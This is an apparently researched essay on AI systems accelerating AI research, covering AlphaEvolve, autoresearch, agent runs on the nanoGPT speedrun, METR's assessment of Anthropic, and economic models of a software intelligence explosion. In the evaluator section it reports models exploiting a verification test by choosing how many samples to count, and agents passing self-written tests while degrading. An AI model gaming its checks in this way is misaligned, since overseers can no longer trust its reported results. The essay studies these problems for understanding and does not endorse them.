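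AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small and heavily used routine, in Gemini's own training code. The evolved version ran 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it simplified a circuit for a forthcoming AI chip.

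This is a real loop, since Gemini helped reduce Gemini's training time, but it is weak. Halving the training time would take about seventy successive savings of 1%. Shortening training by 1% also doesn't by itself make the model better at finding the next saving, an improvement that Sunehag's criterion requires.

Each program AlphaEvolve produces is specific to one problem, but the method works on many. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. Google DeepMind reports setting up most of these experiments in hours, but setup can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering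 the constraints and rewards that would steer it to valid solutions.

### Autoresearch

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a minimal version of the idea, built around three files. An AI agent edits the first, which contains the design and training code for a small language model. The agent may not edit the second, which prepares the data and measures the result. A person writes the agent's instructions in the third. The agent makes a change, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. It can run about 100 experiments overnight on a single chip.

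Karpathy ran a private version on a 12-layer model. By Schmid's account, some 700 experiments produced about 20 changes that also worked elsewhere. When Karpathy applied the changes to a 24-layer model, the time his open-source training code, nanochat, needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*. The software vendor Apidog reports that a second round cut the time to 1.65 hours. In June 2026, a system from the company Recursive reached the previous best result on autoresearch's own small benchmark 1.3 times as fast, according to Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*.

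The human-made records show a limit on such a loop. In the five weeks before Karpathy's run, people had cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.02. Most of that came from switching to a different training dataset, which took the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, according to *nanochat*. An agent in the published version of autoresearch couldn't have made that switch, because the data are set in the file it isn't allowed to edit.

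The agent, a commercial model such as Claude, is unchanged at the end of the night. It has improved the recipe for training a different model, which is about as capable as GPT-2 and far too weak to take over the research. So autoresearch, much like Anthropic's internal speed-up test, automates one step of the loop without closing it. METR (2026) also warns that progress on toy problems may be weak evidence about training code that experts have already optimised heavily. Some improvements do carry over. The Muon optimiser, a rule for updating weights that a person invented and that came out of a hobbyist contest, is now used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

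### Larger runs in 2026

That contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, has become the main public test of AI agents as researchers. In an April 2026 note, METR classified all 77 records up to March, which together cut the training time 31-fold. Four of them are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. All four are shallow or moderate improvements, though recent human records mostly look similar.

Prime Intellect then ran agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps, where fewer is better. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the company reports that agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks and reached 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. The agents relied heavily on methods that people had published, and when they were allowed to use only new ideas, they could not improve on the baseline. Staff intervened about 100 times, often just to check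 on progress.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August, tested 18 models without internet access, starting from 3,290 steps. The human record had by then fallen to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 81.7% of the gap. That is a large advance for unaided work, even though the company chose the most promising of several attempts and continued from there. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

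GPT-5.5 appears in both experiments. It got down to 2,950 steps in May, when it could read other people's submissions, but only to 3,234 in August without them. Its August run lasted about a day, so the comparison exaggerates the value of the borrowed ideas, but they probably account for a good part of the difference.

### What checks the improvement

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that a self-improving system can learn from, and observe that systems with more reliable signals have improved themselves more.

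| Signal, strongest first | What it establishes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The change meets its specification | Few tasks have a complete specification |
| Tests, compilers, benchmarks | The change works on the cases tried | Wrong code can pass, and long searches find the gaps |
| Learned judges, such as a model that grades answers | The judge approves | Training rewards whatever the judge overrates |
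| Self-assessment, such as a model's own confidence | The model agrees with itself | Confident mistakes earn the most reward |

The ranking explains why the Gödel machine has remained an ideal while the Darwin Gödel Machine runs, because a proof is the safest signal but the hardest to obtain. It also explains why the successful loops improve code. Chen and colleagues call their finding a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law, and other causes could contribute, since experiments on code take few resources as well as being easy to check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a related pattern, a correlation of −0.75 between how many self-improvement loops researchers have closed in a field and how hard its results are to verify. That measures where people have built loops, which isn't quite the same as how well the loops work.

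In a more direct test, which Chen and colleagues cite, models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. With no outside information, the amount of real change per round fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single verification step in the third round led them to make real changes again.

Self-improvement has a limit even with a perfect checker. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) compared versions of a program-repair agent over 36,864 paired runs. Feedback on failed attempts let the agent succeed with fewer calls to the checker, but the set of tasks it could solve stayed the same. It solved a new kind of task only after a change in what the checker's rules permitted.

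### Is the dependence temporary?

All these systems take a base model, an evaluator, computing power and a goal from outside. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can reply that these are only early prototypes, and that reply is stronger for some inputs than for others.

The agent depends quite heavily on its base model. Zhang and colleagues name rewriting the agent's own training script as a next step, and A-Evolve-Training shows a system running part of that process at a substantial scale. The obstacle seems to be the cost of training more than any limit in principle. But training a new model from scratch produces a successor, so an agent that escapes its dependence this way is no longer improving itself under the narrowest definition of the self.

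The goal will probably always come from outside the system, but this may hardly affect the speed of improvement. Even the Gödel machine gets its utility function from a user, and it could replace that function only after using it to prove that the replacement was worthwhile. People need to supply a goal such as "build a better AI researcher" only once. The goal can still be wrong, and Chen and colleagues point out that a loop with an honest evaluator may keep optimising an objective that is no longer worth pursuing.

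Each round of self-improvement needs a new supply of computing power. Better code can get more out of the chips a model already has, which may be enough for a short spurt of growth, but a model can't produce more chips by editing its scaffold.

The evaluator is the hardest case, because it becomes less reliable as models find ways to exploit it. Prime Intellect froze its verification program after earlier models had exploited the statistical test, for instance by choosing how many samples to count. There is evidence that models can help with evaluation. Prime Intellect had given its agents a slightly wrong estimate of the random noise in the results, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agents measured the noise themselves. Those runs cluster near the top of the ranking. A-Evolve-Training went further and changed its search after detecting that its internal score was setting records while its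 external score stayed flat. It could detect this only because it had an external score for comparison.

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examined what happens when agents write their own tests as they improve. Weaker agents often spoiled good strategies while still passing their own easy tests. Stronger agents were steadier but still misjudged how well they would do once conditions changed. The paper concludes that reliable self-improvement needs an acceptance signal that the agent cannot write, see or directly optimise.

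So a single model seems likely to keep needing an outside evaluator, at least with current methods. Rather than a person, that evaluator could be a second AI system that writes the tests and keeps them hidden. A lab that ran both systems would not need an evaluator from outside the lab. It is unknown how much outside information the lab would still need. Chen and colleagues report theoretical results that a loop fed only its own output degrades, but nobody has measured how small the share of outside information can be before that happens.

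## How much of a lab's research is done by its own AI?

Drawing the boundary around the whole lab puts the tests and the computers inside it, but leaves open how much of the lab's progress comes from the models and how much from the staff. Anthropic's published figures seem to conflict. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much AI research AI performs, and on that measure Claude led only 26% of the company's model research and development. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously* (2026) explains that by "leading" Anthropic means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Neither figure shows how much faster Anthropic improves its models because of Claude.

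### From a faster task to a faster lab

Claims about AI research often mix up four quantities: the share of code that AI writes, its speed on a task, the output of each researcher, and the pace of the whole lab's progress. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 working days. She spends 50 of them writing and debugging code, and the other 50 deciding what to try, waiting for experiments, interpreting results and getting colleagues to agree. An AI then takes over the coding and does it ten times as fast. The coding now takes 5 days and the whole project 55, so she finishes about 1.8 times as many projects a year. If the AI coded instantly, the project would still take 50 days, so her output could at most double. This is an example of Amdahl's law from computer science, which says that the part of a job that has not sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

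| Quantity | In the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Nearly 100% | Whether the code was worth writing |
| Speed on a task | 10 times | The other half of the work |
| Output per researcher | About 1.8 times | Whether the lab has the chips to test everything |
| Pace of the lab's progress | Probably less than 1.8 times | How much of any change is due to AI |

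The lab's pace is the hardest of these to work out. If its chips were already busy, nearly twice as many projects now compete for them, and some of the time saved on coding is lost to waiting. The pace can also rise for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as a new training method or a larger staff. Anyone who sees a lab's models improving faster needs to know how its chips, staff and methods changed before crediting AI.

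### More code

In Anthropic's June account, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Daily output was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code and not just suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. The timing is decent evidence that Claude caused the increase. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

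Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job. The gain is therefore the value of having fewer errors, which may be far less than four years of an engineer's salary.

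Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. When the company ran this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which skilled engineers had missed. Many of the staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not all of them agree.

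### Faster tasks

The tenfold speed-up in the example is realistic for some jobs. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two to three days. Anthropic described a larger case in a presentation to investors before selling its shares to the public, which Willison (2026) transcribed. Moving Claude to a new make of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, but in 2026 Mythos got it running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. Companies choose their best examples for investors, so these cases show what is possible rather than what is typical.

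Anthropic's repeated test on training code, which showed a 52-fold speed-up, is more systematic but covers one narrow kind of work. Anthropic's broadest measure is the success rate in real coding sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another Claude model judges whether a session succeeded, and the rate also changes when people ask for different things.

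The most impressive result on a research problem comes from an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, and scored each method by how much of that gap it closed. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another, closed 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing.

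The comparison shows that a lab can buy a lot of competent research for less than the cost of a researcher. It doesn't show that an hour of Claude's research was worth more than an hour of human research, because the two people worked for only a week and put in perhaps a tenth as many hours as the agents. A more serious weakness for the lab as a whole is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. In Burtsev's terms, the agents had a lot of autonomy but little operational closure, because little of the gain could go into the next Claude. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the problem had a clear floor and ceiling, which made it much easier to automate than most.

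METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

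A model with a 27-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks of that length, so somebody has to check its work. This takes minutes where a program can check the answer, but a subtly wrong research finding may take up more of a researcher's time than the model saved. The horizon also describes one model working on a task that somebody has already written down. It is good evidence that a lab could delegate longer tasks each season, but only indirect evidence of how quickly the lab improves.

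### More output per researcher

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. A tenfold speed-up would have to cover five sixths of a researcher's work to quadruple their output, by the same arithmetic as in the 100-day project. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

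Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its rough best guess is that AI helped about as much as making the staff work 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It also suggests that Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in some detail would answer closer to 1.5 than 4. The survey's wording may explain part of the gap. An engineer can honestly report producing four times as much if the extra output is mostly tools and experiments that were not worth doing by hand, but the lab then gains far less than it would from four times the staff.

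There are other reasons to distrust such answers. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which AI seems to speed developers up. The trial has also become hard to repeat, because many developers no longer want to work without AI, and those who refuse to take part are probably the ones it helps most. But the trial is still a reason to be wary of people's own estimates of how much faster they have become. In May, METR (2026) made the same complaint about an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had relied on in its February risk report. METR thought the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing made it of little use as evidence about risk.

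According to usage records in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of the research organisation went from modest use of coding agents in January to more than $600 worth of use a day by mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth a day. Willison noticed that much of the rise came abruptly in late July, and guesses that staff got access then to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

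These figures measure what goes into research, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still counts as a full day. The number of experiments per researcher is closer to a measure of output. It reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a lot, so researchers could have run more experiments even without agents. Attendance at office hours is perhaps more convincing evidence. Several teams at OpenAI held them for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Attendance wasn't intended as a measure of productivity, and researchers had little reason to stop asking for help unless they were getting it elsewhere.

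OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction is still substantial. In the six months before the report, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. To finish a day's work, then, the agents quite often needed somebody to notice that they were going wrong.

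### The pace of the whole lab

The best evidence about a lab's overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times.

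Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR reached its estimate. Anthropic keeps an index that combines its models' scores on many benchmarks, adapted from one by the research organisation Epoch AI. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain that drop, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

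METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would now be about 1.2, so AI multiplies it by roughly 1.7. This is smaller than the staff's fourfold estimate, as expected from Amdahl's law. The estimates also use different baselines, since METR compared the present with a period when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI, whereas the survey asked them to imagine having none.

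The main rival explanation is that people found a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress among these models was two to three times as fast as among the others. Reasoning models first appeared in late 2024, in the middle of METR's comparison period, so the earlier pace averages slower and faster months. Some of the apparent doubling could come from this. METR acknowledges that the historical rate may have been unusually slow and that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise attributes part of the recent gain to progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding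 success.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the doubling. But training compute could have kept growing at its old rate throughout, so the doubling does not establish self-sustaining acceleration as Cunningham and colleagues define it.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it might help competitors. The redactions cover the estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been especially valuable. In the investor presentation, Anthropic describes its progress in "compute multipliers". A multiplier of 4 lets the company train the same model with a quarter of the computing power, and successive multipliers compound. How quickly a lab finds them, with and without AI, would be better evidence about its research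 than any count of code. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the evidence on automated AI research insufficient in general, because it depends on what companies choose to release.

The wording of such releases matters too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

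The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. The company wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

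### Will friction hold the lab back?

In his essay for Interconnects, Nathan Lambert bases his case for "lossy self-improvement" on how labs build models. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as how well a model predicts text, but a leading model has to be good at many things. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. The best researchers are valuable because they can get many ideas to work together, and he doubts that practice at improving one number develops that skill. He remembers similar excitement around 2020 about programs that searched for better model designs, but those programs never changed how he worked.

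Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher who directs three or four gains a lot. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Letting the agents find their own tasks helps less than it might, because copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas. Finally, managers have to decide who gets the chips, which Lambert thinks is a small but permanent source of friction. Most improvements that agents make today need less than a million dollars of computing a day, and he doubts that a company would give models billions of dollars' worth to experiment with on their own.

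OpenAI's figures don't yet settle the point about numbers of agents. Its average of 3.1 agent-days per human day is in the range where Lambert expects large gains. The heaviest users spend more than ten times as much as the median researcher, so some people can keep far more agents busy, but OpenAI has not published what the extra agents achieved. Anthropic has already met the kind of friction Lambert describes. Besides the queue for code review, its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and proposals than the company can pursue.

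A closely related objection is that AI can't drive progress while people still choose the problems. Anthropic replies that sudden breakthroughs contribute less than people think. Ideas such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says Claude is now very good at this. On this account, the pace of research depends mostly on how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly it gets the results.

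Both sides think that AI will make the industry extremely good at step-by-step improvement. Lambert doubts that this will produce the occasional new approach that later steps depend on, and no published result from a lab shows an AI finding one. If a new approach is needed only every few years, as Anthropic believes, going without one would hardly slow progress over the next year or two. Lambert could therefore be right about the long run even if the labs report excellent progress through 2027.

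Anthropic goes further and claims that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, because people could concentrate on setting direction, which is a few per cent of the work. The 100-day project suggests a weaker conclusion. If setting direction takes 5 of the 100 days and AI does everything else instantly, output per researcher rises twentyfold and then stops rising. That gain would be enormous, but it would compound only if AI kept reducing the remaining 5 days, or if each decision led to more progress than the one before.

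METR's assessment counts against the strongest versions of the friction argument. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the details. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says this finding covers the next year. Davidson concludes that a shortage of computing power can't be as strict a limit as some economists had thought, since AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace without running into it. He still finds it plausible that the shortage will constrain progress later.

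### What people still decide

At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company sorted its agents' work into six stages of research, from deciding what to do to communicating the results. The agents' work in every stage grew between January and August 2026, and they moved beyond writing code into giving technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal part of their work. OpenAI measured this by the amount of text the agents produced, which probably makes planning look smaller than it is, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. Even so, the interventions in day-long tasks also suggest that agents do little high-level planning.

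Anthropic has tried to test this kind of judgment directly. It took 129 moments from real research sessions, each just before a researcher went in an unhelpful direction, and asked various Claude models what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The improvement between models is informative, but the 64% overstates how well the model's judgment compares with a researcher's, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher was about to make a mistake.

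In a second set of 127 moments, in which the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If these rates held in general, a model that replaced the researcher would choose better more than half the time only if people went astray at more than two thirds of such moments. A model could still be valuable as an adviser if the researcher could tell its good warnings from its bad ones. That also takes judgment, and Anthropic lists knowing which results to trust, choosing problems and recognising a dead end among the things that people still do better.

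These advantages may not last. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers at Anthropic told METR's staff of "signs of life". OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. The decision to scale up, pause or release a model, unlike the rest, does not have to pass to whoever is best at research. A lab could keep that decision with people even after its models had better scientific judgment than its staff, but it would have to accept any delay this caused while its competitors went ahead.

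## When does a feedback loop keep accelerating by itself?

If AI doubles a lab's pace of research, that alone is a one-time speedup. Progress keeps accelerating only if the resulting better models also speed up the next round of research, by enough to offset improvements becoming harder to find. Economists have a standard way of comparing these two effects, and several have applied it to AI since 2025.

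### Diminishing returns

They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology advances. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. As a simple example, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The equation gives the speed at which *A* improves, written *Ȧ*:

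*Ȧ* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The parameter β reflects how quickly good ideas run out. For example, a lab can remove duplicated text from its training data only once, and the next improvement is usually harder to find.

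Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to *L*^λ divided by *A*^β. If β is 0.5, then once algorithms are four times as efficient, the same researchers improve them at half the original percentage rate. Whenever β is above zero, growth keeps slowing if the number of researchers is fixed, and steady growth requires more researchers every year.

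The exponent 1−β is an elasticity. It is 0.5 in this example, so a 1% rise in *A* raises the amount of new improvement each year by 0.5%. Growth would accelerate without extra staff only if this elasticity were above 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that historical estimates for software and AI algorithms, like those for older industries, are below 1.

### Adding AI to the equation

Once AI can do research, progress feeds back by a second route. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its two steps. Suppose that a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and that each 1% gain in capability adds 0.3% to the yearly amount of new improvement. The loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the two routes together exceed 1:

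direct effect of efficiency on new improvement + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new improvement) > 1

With a direct effect of 0.5, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates with no growth in staff or chips. If either step of the AI loop is half as strong, the total falls to 0.8 and growth slows. AI still speeds up research, but not enough to offset the diminishing returns.

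Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the same balance with a toy example. One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. Doubling the AI's efficiency takes two papers, and so two months, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

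### Is the loop strong enough today?

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute (the computing power used to test ideas) into a single quantity called research effort. They then rewrite the condition as three numbers whose product must exceed 1.

The return to research is the long-run percentage improvement in algorithms from each extra 1% of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The effect of efficiency on capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Among past models, each doubling of training compute came with a rise of about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, which is an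 elasticity of 6.5 in the equation's units.

The last number, *e*, is the proportional rise in research effort that comes from using a model one point better. Nobody has measured it, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be. For 1 × *e* × 6.5 to exceed 1, *e* must exceed about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would cross the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

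A rough estimate of the actual figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's research staff reported producing about four times as much with AI. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16, or about 0.09 per point, which makes the product of the three numbers only 0.56. Put another way, a 16-point gain normally takes about 12 times as much training compute. With a return to research of 1, a twelvefold gain in efficiency would sustain the loop only if it made research 12 times as productive, rather than the four times that staff reported.

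The inputs come from several different boundaries:

| Input | Value | What it rests on | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 3 times a year | 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 | Ecosystem |
| Growth of research effort | 3 times a year | Staff numbers at leading labs and the world's stock of AI chips | Lab and economy |
| Effect of efficiency on capability | 6.5 | Training compute and ECI scores of many developers' models | Ecosystem |
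| Gain in researchers' output | 4 times | A survey of Anthropic's staff | Lab |
| Gain in capability over the same period | 16 points | Two Claude models | Lab |

The calculation therefore describes neither one lab nor the whole field. A lab gets many of its algorithms from outside, so crediting it with the field's progress overstates what its own research achieves. A survey of one leading lab, meanwhile, probably overstates how much AI helps the field's average researcher. The last two rows don't quite match either, because the staff were answering about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run to Opus 4.8.

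Changing one input can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, covering every stage of building a model, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 0.07, below the estimated *e* of 0.09. Errors in the other direction are at least as likely. If the true gain in output were Redwood Research's figure of 1.55 times instead of 4, *e* would be less than 0.03. Even an accurate figure for people's output would overstate the effect on research effort, because effort also includes chips.

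The average also doesn't show any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, *e* would be 0.17 for those points, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. The data support the claim that it is getting stronger better than the claim that it is not yet self-sustaining.

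### The case for an explosion from software alone

Forethought considers a later stage, when AI can do all the work of AI research, and supposes that the stock of chips then stops growing. Eth and Davidson call runaway progress under these conditions a "software intelligence explosion", where software includes algorithms, training data and scaffolds. They expect an enormous workforce, because a data centre that can train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and probably millions within a few years. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1, where *r* is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far.

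This is the same quantity as the return to research. The other two numbers drop out because doubling the efficiency of fully automated research doubles the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 would put a fully automated field exactly on the threshold if research needed only researchers. Today's loop may be weak mainly because AI still does only part of the work.

Eth and Davidson start from past estimates of *r*, such as 1.4 for image recognition and 0.8 for computer chess. They adjust the range to between 1 and 4, because most of these estimates leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past progress relied on a growing supply of chips. Both adjustments are educated guesses, and the final range allows for progress that either accelerates or slows down.

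Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what would follow full automation. In their simulations, software progress first becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It then speeds up or slows down according to *r*, for which they use a median of 1.2. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%. The results depend heavily on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden assume between 6 and 16 further factors of ten, and say that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

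Using *r* in this way assumes that enough mediocre researchers equal one excellent one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops that assumption by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed AI workforce has to spread across more and more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

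Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for the loop to keep accelerating by itself. Progress explodes in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this figure is not a probability. He has greater confidence that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. His sources' estimates of how fast efficiency improves range from about 9% a year to more than 200%, and knowing the true rate would remove nearly half of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

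The capability estimate of 3.45 seems less secure than it first appears, because Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task a person could finish within the AI's time horizon. But choosing which experiment to run may take a researcher one minute and still be among the last things AI learns to do well.

### Can more researchers make up for too few experiments?

Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, which he considers one of the biggest potential obstacles. A lab needs researchers to come up with ideas, and it needs chips to test them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, for example through better-chosen experiments. If σ is below 1, neither input is much use without enough of the other, so adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips eventually achieves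 almost nothing. Davidson and Houlden assume σ is exactly 1.

In Whitfill and Wu's model (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025), automated research leads to a software explosion if σ is above 1 and much the same condition as Forethought's holds. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

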